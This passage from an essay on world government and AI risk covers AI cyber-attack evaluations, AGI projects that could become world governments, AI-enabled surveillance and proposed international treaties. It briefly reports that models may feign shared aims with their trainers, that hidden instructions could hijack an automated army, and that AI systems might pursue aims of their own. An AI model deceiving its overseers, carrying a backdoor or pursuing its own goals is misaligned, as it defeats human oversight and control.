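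Other readers thought that defences might be enough, since a technology that can design a virus may also design a cure. Huemer answered that destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalled that when Soviet leaders considered building a missile defence, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told them that the United States would build more missiles. A reader called Brian noticed that Huemer had claimed the opposite in his earlier book, where he argued that armies would shrink in a society without governments because defence is cheaper than attack. Neither claim is likely to hold for every technology.

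Brian also expected smaller disasters to give warning before anyone could kill everybody. If so, people could wait for evidence before giving up their privacy. Bostrom answers that states have feared nuclear war for decades and still haven't got rid of the weapons.

### A numerical test

A simple calculation gives the highest risk of tyranny at which a world government is still worth having. Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10 percent without a world government and 2 percent with one. Let *t* be the chance that a world government which prevents extinction becomes a lasting tyranny, and *v* the value of a future under that tyranny.

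Without a world government, the expected value of the future is 0.90. With one, it is 0.98 × (1 − *t* + *tv*). The world government is better only if

*t* < (1 − 0.90/0.98) ÷ (1 − *v*).

If lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, *v* is 0 and the limit is about 8.2 percent. For other values it moves as follows:

| Value of lasting tyranny | Highest acceptable risk of tyranny |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (half as good as a free future) | 16.3% |
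| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 8.2% |
| −1 (as bad as a free future is good) | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.7% |

One of Huemer's readers suggested that tyranny might halve the quality of future lives, which corresponds to the first row. Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", which corresponds to the last two rows. Two people who agree about every probability can therefore disagree about world government because they differ on whether life under a tyranny is worth living.

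If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the highest acceptable risk of tyranny is roughly the number of percentage points by which a world government would reduce the risk of extinction. If a world government cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the limit would be 0.8 percent. If the chance of totalitarianism were 25 percent, as Caplan estimates, a world government would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it were above 26.5 percent. But his figure covers many centuries and every route to unification, so it is not a good estimate for a carefully designed federation.

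The calculation so far assumes that separate states carry no risk of lasting global tyranny. Bostrom's reply to Caplan suggests that they do, since one country might conquer the rest. If that risk were 2 percent, the limit would rise from 8.2 to 10 percent. If treaties could instead reduce the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent without a world government, the limit would fall to 3.1 percent.

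How long a tyranny lasts matters even more. Caplan's estimate is for a tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years, but a thousand years is only 0.1 percent of the million that Huemer imagines. If those thousand years were worthless and people were free for the rest of the time, the future would still be worth 0.999. The world government would then be the better choice even if tyranny were certain, provided humanity survived it. On this scale, the argument from tyranny can be as strong as the argument from extinction only if the tyranny is close to permanent. But for someone who cares only about the next few generations, a thousand years of tyranny is as bad as permanent tyranny.

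A presumption of liberty breaks the tie when the risk of tyranny is exactly 8.2 percent, and it also matters when people are unsure of the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the risk is 2 percent and a one-third chance that it is 15 percent. The average is 6.3 percent, so a bare comparison favours the world government. But this person is only about 67 percent sure that the true risk is below 8.2 percent. If the burden of proof requires 90 percent confidence, the advocates of world government have not met it.

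The presumption in favour of liberty needs its own justification. If the calculation already gives tyranny a very low value, demanding extra proof because tyranny is so terrible counts the same harm twice. People who believe liberty is a right can avoid this problem, because their objection does not depend on the calculation. Irreversibility could also justify asking for extra proof, but extinction is irreversible too, so the same reason counts equally against a refusal that leads to it.

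### Is destructive power spreading?

Bostrom and Huemer both fear that small groups will gain the power to do enormous harm. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from computer security. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on its tests of two AI models from the American company OpenAI. The report describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which specialists had hardened against attack and which had no deliberately planted way in.

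Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. Experts had spent five months building the network. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an older 32-step simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a small, undefended network.

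These results show what the models can do under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

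A company can monitor and restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's tests found a gap of four to seven months. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

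If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. However, AISI warned earlier in the year that past gaps might not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. The direction still fits Huemer's account of technology rather well. A skill that recently belonged to a few experts has become easy to obtain, and once people have copied a model, nobody can recall every copy.

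However, while attacks on hospitals and power grids can kill, no known cyberattack has come anywhere near Bostrom's threshold. Biology is more relevant to killing a billion people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. Even with good instructions, someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

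Defenders use the same technology. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in one month of autumn 2026 the volunteers and companies who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand security flaws. Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, partly because good open-weight models were cheap. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and their tools gave them no new abilities, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

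Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now because defenders cannot use it as freely, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can let an AI agent try almost anything, while a defender who does the same may break a system that customers depend on. Defenders still have a lead of several months, because they can use the strongest closed models to find flaws before most attackers have anything as good.

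The reply that defences may suffice is more convincing for attacks on computers than for an engineered pandemic. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. By contrast, scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of the disease's appearance, but regulators did not authorise the first ones in Europe and North America until December 2020, and most of the world's people waited much longer.

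Even for pandemics, governments have options short of watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply all synthetic DNA, and that laboratories could run background checks on people who work with dangerous organisms. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so governments can regulate that training far more easily than the glass and batteries in the imagined Szilard case. Such measures would not intrude on most people's lives. They also might not require a world government, unless a state with the relevant laboratories or computers refused to adopt them.

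## How AI could entrench a world government, 2014 to 2026

Governments may want to control powerful AI because of what individuals could do with it, but AI could also give one government or company power over everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let someone dominate the world. Researchers have since asked whether AI would also help a tyrant keep that power.

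### Two routes to a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse describe two routes to a world government in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Both begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over much of research, including research on AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. If this continues after AI matches human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. One country or coalition might then become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Or the major powers might agree on a common authority to manage the changes and stop racing one another.

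Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how one country could pull ahead without a war. Today a large economy does not grow faster than a small one merely because it is large, so the ratio between them stays about the same. AGI could change this. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more of them. In a simple model of this process, an economy that starts with output *Y*₀ will, after time *t*, produce

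*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is a constant. The larger *Y*₀ is, the sooner the number in brackets approaches zero and output soars. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40 percent. By the time the larger bloc's output has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one's has only about tripled, and the larger bloc has 98 percent of the total.

The leading bloc must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise this to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced computer chips by itself, but an economy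 growing that fast would soon recover the loss.

A more serious objection is that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader invented, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it adapted American training methods for its R1 model. American companies would also want to sell their AI's services abroad. If an American AI showed German workers how to build better robots, those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this spread, the American government would have to forbid such sales, keep out spies and hackers, and stop foreigners from taking apart exported machines. Forethought concludes that one country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort of this kind. A small group might make that effort after a coup, or the United States and its allies might extend their present export controls on AI chips.

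Such an effort would restrict liberty at home before it gave anyone power over the rest of the world, because a government would have to tell companies across much of its economy whom they could trade with. People would therefore have some warning, and in a democracy they could vote against it. Even a country with 98 percent of world output might leave the others to govern themselves, although they would depend on its choosing to do so.

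If the major powers formed a world government by agreement, states could bargain over its constitution while they still had armies and could refuse to sign, though they might not have long. The committee that drafted a world constitution in Chicago in the 1940s took more than two years. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, more than twenty years' worth of inventions would arrive in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a constitution agreed this way could last for an extremely long time, because a world government would have no competitors and could use AI to preserve itself.

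### The first AGI project as a world government

In its note of January 2026, Forethought describes a quicker path, in which the organisation that builds AGI becomes the government. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developers find out how to make AGI do what they intend.
2. They must decide who has the last word when the AGI's instructions are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board.
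3. AGI soon leads to superintelligence, which puts the project far ahead of everyone else.
4. Unless other people stop it quickly, the board then decides what happens to the world, including whether to give any power back.

For the third step to hold, AI would have to improve so fast that rivals a few months behind could not catch up, and keep improving until it produced overwhelming abilities, not just a modest lead. The project would also have to manage without outsiders, such as foreign chip makers who could cut off its supplies.

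Forethought argues only that nobody can rule these assumptions out, which is a reason to prepare for the scenario but little evidence of how likely it is. The assumption about concentration looks the weakest, since Forethought itself, in its work on economic growth, expects technology to spread unless a government works hard to stop it. But a project that moved fast enough might disarm its rivals before the technology spread.

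The outcome also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its government has an army and can watch the company or take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding the equipment it needs to make chips. They would find it hardest to restrain a project run by a group of governments, because the group would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

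### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought nevertheless prefers a project run by several governments, because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. So this arrangement would best protect the members from a dictator among them, but it would also make it easiest for them to dominate everyone else.

Forethought holds its proposals weakly, and claims only that the danger of an accidental world government makes them more attractive than they would otherwise be:

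- *Democratic governments would run the project.* An AGI that a company built might answer to its chief executive, who could then become a dictator.
- *Each member would have a fixed and weighted share of the votes.* With one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country might take control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
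- *The agreement would expire after a set number of years.* Its members would then negotiate a better one with the help of AI.
- *Outsiders would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.* They would then have less reason to steal the technology, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack.

Weighted votes could undo much of the protection that comes from having several governments. Suppose five democracies each have an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian. If they have equal votes, the chance that authoritarian governments gain a majority is about 6 percent. If one country has more than half the votes, the chance is 20 percent, the same as if that country had built AGI alone. The United States might well demand such a share. The risks are also not independent, since democracy has recently declined in many countries at once.

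The model for the time limit is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, which its members replaced in 1973. But Intelsat carried only telephone calls and television, and members who disliked the new terms could have left safely. By the time an AGI project's agreement expired, the countries that controlled the project might no longer need anyone else's consent.

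### Leaving out most of humanity

The proposal to admit only democracies would exclude about three-quarters of the world's people, by V-Dem's count. Forethought argues that this is acceptable, partly because the United States would probably refuse to share so much power with the whole world and might build AGI alone if others insisted. Forethought also argues that including the rest of the world would add fairly little moral diversity. Moving from one dictator to an electorate of a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while moving from several hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only ten or twenty.

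The most controversial reason is that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

These figures are weak evidence about how people would vote in a world election. Someone who likes strong leaders may still expect to be able to vote them out. In Ghassim and Pauli's survey, the United States, which would probably lead the project, was the only country without a majority for a democratic world government. The 31 percent figure isn't especially reassuring either, since the Nazis won only 33 percent of the vote in the last free German election before Hitler became chancellor.

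The argument about moral diversity concerns the range of values that would shape the distant future, not whether the people left out of the project would be free. In the 1930s Britain was a democracy at home but ruled India without the consent of most Indians. An AGI project run by democracies could similarly rule most of humanity without its consent, and on the republican view of liberty those people would be unfree even if the project treated them kindly.

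Excluding autocracies makes it harder for existing dictators to gain control of the authority, but it leaves most people subject to a power they did not elect and cannot escape. Assurances help only if outsiders can do something when the project breaks them, and in Forethought's scenario they probably could not. Offering membership to any country that became democratic, as in Koenig-Archibugi's universal republic, would make the exclusion less objectionable. The project would then have to revise its fixed voting shares whenever a country joined, and existing members would have to agree to smaller ones.

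### What surveillance can already do

A world government could keep power for a long time if it could find its opponents before they organised. The best evidence on this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police use of facial recognition there, combining 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province.

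It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but does not depend on what the police have bought. It compared how much unrest rose in favourable weather in prefectures with more and less police AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half.

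Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, also made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't due to some prefectures being better at adopting technology. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits did desk jobs.

Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the AI industry. Within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 49 percent more software than would otherwise be expected, including products for ordinary customers. Such contracts also tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export. This counts against the hope that a repressive government must fall behind in technology, at least in this field.

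The study is good evidence that AI can reduce protest, although the basic estimate is statistically rather weak and becomes firmer only after adjusting for population. It covers only protests that depend on the weather, and a mass movement with deep grievances might be harder to stop. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Chinese police could also buy from companies that competed in a world market, whereas a world government would have no market outside its borders.

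Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries. They used audits, official documents, leaked material and investigative reports to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present condition. At each stage they looked for features that helped the authorities coerce people, escape oversight or single out minorities.

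| System | Use | Some of what the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Policing in Xinjiang, China | Combines medical, biometric, location and phone data about Uyghurs; simple rules then determine whom to detain |
| Sfera | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Led to the detention of 141 people over protests, as of 2022 |
| Lavender | Choosing Israeli military targets in Gaza | Misidentified about 10 percent of people; analysts reportedly took 20 seconds to check a target |
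| Flock Safety | Reading number plates in the United States | Operates in more than 6,000 cities; police often log only vague reasons for a search |
| Live facial recognition vans | Finding suspects in Britain | Operators have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged foreigners more often in tests; the city dismantled it |

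Sania and colleagues found many of the same features that help repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as linked databases and unenforced safeguards. They had expected these features to differ greatly. They also found that repression did not require very advanced AI. The system in Xinjiang uses sophisticated cameras, but its rules for detaining people are crude. A world government could therefore watch its people closely without superintelligence, and it might use surveillance unlawfully even if it had a democratic origin.

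But six cases cannot show how common these features are, and the researchers did not look for features that might prevent repression. Their results do not mean that AI is equally harmful in democracies and autocracies. Officials formally dismantled only one of the systems, in Amsterdam, after audits showed that it was biased. This is a single example, but it suggests that people's ability to reverse a mistake depends greatly on the kind of government they have.

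Other forms of surveillance are still largely conjecture. Researchers are testing AI lie detectors, and a reliable one would let a ruler question every official about their loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that better surveillance could also expose people planning a coup, so it might protect a democratic world government as well as a despotic one.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Even a dictator needs people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can change sides. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled police and soldiers to stop them, but the local commanders held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an army and police force of drones and robots designed to obey the ruler would remove this restraint.

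No government today has machines that can replace nearly everyone whose cooperation it needs, and the idea that machines could do so is still conjecture. They would have to repair equipment, guard prisons and collect taxes as well as fight. But some of the human checks on rulers have already weakened. Chinese police need fewer officers on patrol, and a military analyst who spends 20 seconds on a target exercises little judgement.

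Automation might also make a ruler less secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could take over an automated army by hacking it or by hiding secret instructions in its software. A programmer who did this might not have to persuade anyone, whereas a general who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade other officers. Such a takeover might shorten one ruler's time in power without making the subjects any freer, because whoever took over would have the same obedient army.

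Designers could instead build military AI that refused unlawful orders, but the old constitutional problem of who controls the army would remain. Someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and whoever had the authority to change that decision could abuse it. If nobody could change it, people could not correct a mistake.

### Aims that outlive the ruler

Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes softened when successors lost faith in their founders' ideas, and AI might make successors unnecessary. People have preserved constitutions and scriptures for centuries by copying them exactly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could similarly save a copy of an AI model that had proved loyal and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that no new generation of officials would drift from the founder's views.

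Copying a model exactly is already easy because a model is a set of computer files, but the rest of the idea is speculative. Researchers have no generally accepted way to ensure that a model has the aims its developers intended, and some early experiments suggest that models can act as if they share their trainers' aims when they do not.

Exact copies of a text can lead to different decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and forbade it in public schools in 1954, although the relevant constitutional clause had not changed. A frozen AI model might likewise give unexpected answers in situations its makers had not foreseen. Rulers could update the model, but they would risk changing its aims. A world government could postpone updates for longer than an ordinary state, because it would have no rival with a better model.

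MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI might let people make commitments they could never break. Two countries might build a treaty into their automated armies, with each able to check that the other's army would obey it. Or they might leave enforcement to an AI that neither controlled. Such a treaty could stay in force even if both countries came to regret it.

No existing system can automatically enforce a treaty between great powers. Software can already carry out simple financial contracts, but enforcing such a treaty would require automated armies and a trustworthy way to inspect them. If the technology worked, it could entrench a world government by making a bad constitution impossible to amend. It could also protect people from a world government by forcing an AGI project to give up power on an agreed date, or by making the project's promises to outsiders believable.

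### Would markets and democracy adapt?

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that people who fear lock-in pay too little attention to how institutions adapt. They draw a comparison with Karl Marx, who saw that industrialisation pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. Instead, markets created new kinds of work, and voters created the welfare state. Nobody could have foreseen the details, such as a coal miner's descendants working as ultrasound technicians. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to produce similar solutions to the problems of AI.

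They also point out that an early lead often disappears. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but neither dominates the world today. Markets encouraged competitors to find substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. This is a reasonable answer to fears about rich companies, but it is less convincing against Forethought's scenario. The government could break up Standard Oil only because it was far stronger than the company, and no government would be stronger than a project with the only superintelligence. Workers in Marx's time also had bargaining power because employers and armies needed them.

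One argument for democracy is that a leader who needs only a few supporters can buy their loyalty with private rewards, while one who needs millions does better to provide things that benefit everyone. A ruler with a billion dollars could give 100 generals $10 million each. The same money would give 50 million voters only $20 each, so spending it on clean water or better schools would probably win more support.

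Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same theory of political survival to explain why automated armies are dangerous. If a ruler with robot soldiers needs fewer supporters, the theory predicts more private rewards and less concern for the public. The theory therefore supports Goldstein and Salib's conclusion only if leaders still have to win elections.

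Another argument comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolt impossible, the rich would have no reason to offer the vote.

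Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might give ordinary citizens more power to threaten the state, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies. They add that the AI systems controlling the population might have their own aims, so rulers would have to bargain with them. Neither reply is much comfort to someone who fears a repressive world government, because Bostrom treated the spread of such weapons as a reason to consider watching everyone, and a bargain between a ruler and an army of AI systems might leave out the people under their control.

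Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about how democracy corrects errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without knowing which policy is best. This ability becomes more valuable as bad decisions become easier to lock in. That is a reason to want democracy to survive, but it does not show that democracy would survive under a world government that controlled every weapon.

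The best-known argument for AI lock-in, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman published in 2022, assumes a single dominant institution whose military and economic power nobody can contest. Goldstein and Salib call this a strong assumption. Their criticism is a good objection to the claim that AI will lead to lock-in under any system of government, but it does not help to defend a world government, which would come closer than any existing state to being such an institution. In the future Goldstein and Salib imagine, communities belong to many levels of federation, and broader levels require less of their members. This would suit people who presume in favour of liberty much better than a unitary world state would.

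### States that lose control

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could also make states too weak. It borrows Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government might use it to watch and control everyone, creating a "despotic Leviathan". Or companies, criminals and other private groups might gain so much power from AI that the state lost its legitimacy and could no longer govern, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

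Governments may also be slow to use AI well. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system that identified companies that did not exist. Inspectors confirmed the results, but the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. A world government would have many more departments to coordinate. Anyone who assumes it would use AI with perfect efficiency may therefore overestimate its power, at least until AI takes over the administration too.

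The possibility that AI will weaken governments complicates the case against world government. If AI weakens large governments, a world government might break up before it could become a lasting tyranny. If it weakens all governments, keeping separate states would not protect liberty either, since people can lose their freedom to armed gangs as well as to officials. Bullock and colleagues want governments to use AI with meaningful human oversight, technology that protects privacy, and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

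The collapse of order can also make people more willing to accept a despot. In the early 1990s, rival commanders in southern Afghanistan robbed travellers and demanded payment at roadblocks. When the Taliban drove them out in 1994, many people at first welcomed the new rulers because the roads had become safe.

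## The dispute over international authority over AI, 2023 to 2026

A government that oversees AI at home cannot stop a company abroad from building something dangerous. Since 2023, researchers, companies and diplomats have proposed international bodies to deal with this problem. The weakest could only publish reports, while the strongest could forbid research in every country and allow military strikes on data centres.

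### From expert panels to a binding halt

The mildest proposals are for bodies that study AI or bring governments together to discuss it. In November 2023 the United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration on AI's risks at Bletchley Park in England. The United Nations created an expert panel on AI in August 2025, modelled on its climate panel, and it now has its full 40 members, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The panel can advise governments but cannot compel them to act.

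An inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would do more. OpenAI's leaders suggested one for the most powerful AI systems in May 2023, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes. The IAEA inspects hundreds of nuclear sites, but only because states have agreed by treaty to let it in. It can report violations to the Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. North Korea left the nuclear treaty and went on building bombs despite sanctions. A similar agency for AI would have some authority over laboratories but little over a government determined to defy it.

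Some researchers would rather put the most advanced work in one organisation. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Baruch's Authority would have had a similar monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Forethought warns that a joint project might become a world government in practice if AGI led quickly to superintelligence.

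A binding halt would forbid the work everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes that states limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has since published a much more detailed draft treaty.

### The draft agreement against superintelligence

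In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and they think even that risk justifies halting development. The halt might last for decades.

They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

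| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |

The upper limit is quite low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them extensively.

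Training on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Member states would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a facility open to inspection. The owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models. A cluster of exactly 16 chips could stay outside the system because it would need two years of training to reach the upper limit.

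Limits on chips would fail if researchers learned to train equally good models with far fewer chips. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into faster AI chips and better ways of training general-purpose models. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this research, and governments would have to penalise people who did. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

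The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and would at first be its only members. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and adjust the limits, but either government could veto that body's decisions. Any member state could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. The Council would have to approve the request unanimously, so either government could block an inspection of itself. Once the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

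Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions. If these failed, any member state could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against members or non-members, including cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI facilities. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not aim at conquest or a change of government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each case.

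The agreement would have no end date. A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to disable or hand over its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, other states could still attack it.

### Rejection in Washington

No such agreement is possible without the United States. Speaking at the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He did so again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said that people who centralise control in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control", according to AFP.

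This is the tyranny objection, but Kratsios aimed it partly at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum with no power to coerce. Premise 2 of the argument from liberty concerns enforceable restrictions, so it hardly applies to such a forum. Kratsios could reply that forums are a first step towards stronger bodies, but he would then need evidence that states could not stop there.

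The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. The worry that an authoritarian member would help write the rules is old, since Einstein would have let Stalin's government write the first draft of a world constitution. It is a stronger objection to a body with real power than to a standards committee.

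In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said he was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). The administration had not yet decided how to cooperate. That same week Trump signed an order asking companies to let the federal government examine new models before release, so his administration objects to global control but not to all government involvement.

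### Thiel on fear and the one-world state

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has given the tyranny objection a religious form. He presented it in a series of lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and in essays for the Christian magazine First Things, including *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), which he wrote with Sam Wolfe. Thiel associates the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian tradition, with a one-world state. Without the theology, the argument runs roughly as follows:

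1. Technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI could cause a real catastrophe.
2. People who fear a catastrophe will give power to whoever promises them safety.
3. Only a world government can promise safety from a worldwide danger.
4. Such a government would have to control science everywhere, and nobody could escape it.

Thiel thinks this explains why the whole world would submit to one ruler, which older stories about the Antichrist left unclear. He said that a modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as an example of the type.

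The second step is plausible, since people have often accepted emergency powers when they were frightened. But fear of a catastrophe has not so far led to a world government, even after Hiroshima, when the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other more than they feared a catastrophe. Thiel also accepts that the dangers are real, so if he rejects a world government, he still needs another way to prevent a catastrophe.

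Some critics point out that Thiel has invested heavily in technology companies, including military ones, that strict international rules might harm. This is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't show they are false.

The criticism about surveillance is more relevant to the argument. Palantir's software helps intelligence agencies, armies and police forces combine information about people from many databases. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might find such tools useful. Thiel answered that he did not think he was helping to build that future. But a despotic world government could take over the linked databases that national governments had already built. Anyone who fears such a government therefore has reason to want limits on domestic surveillance as well as on international bodies.

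### Ball's case for a narrow role

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears state power as much as Kratsios does. But in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in Hyperdimensional in May 2026, he says the state should manage the risk that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by attacking hospitals and power plants. Ball calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He opposes nearly all regulation of AI, including pauses and bans, and is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction.

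One of Ball's reasons is that companies have too little incentive to prevent a very large disaster. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, a court could take no more than the company was worth, which he put at $800 billion, and everybody else would bear the other 84 percent of the loss.

Ball's main reason is that he expects national security officials to try to control AI and keep it from the public once they understand what it can do. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will then have no say. He would rather define the state's role narrowly in advance, with private institutions standing between the government and the companies.

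Ball's argument concerns the United States, but it would also apply to an international authority. If a serious AI disaster is likely, frightened governments might create such an authority in a hurry, and Bostrom saw the same danger with surveillance. But the argument depends on the forecast of a disaster. If none comes, the limited authority that people set up to prevent an unlimited one may have been unnecessary.

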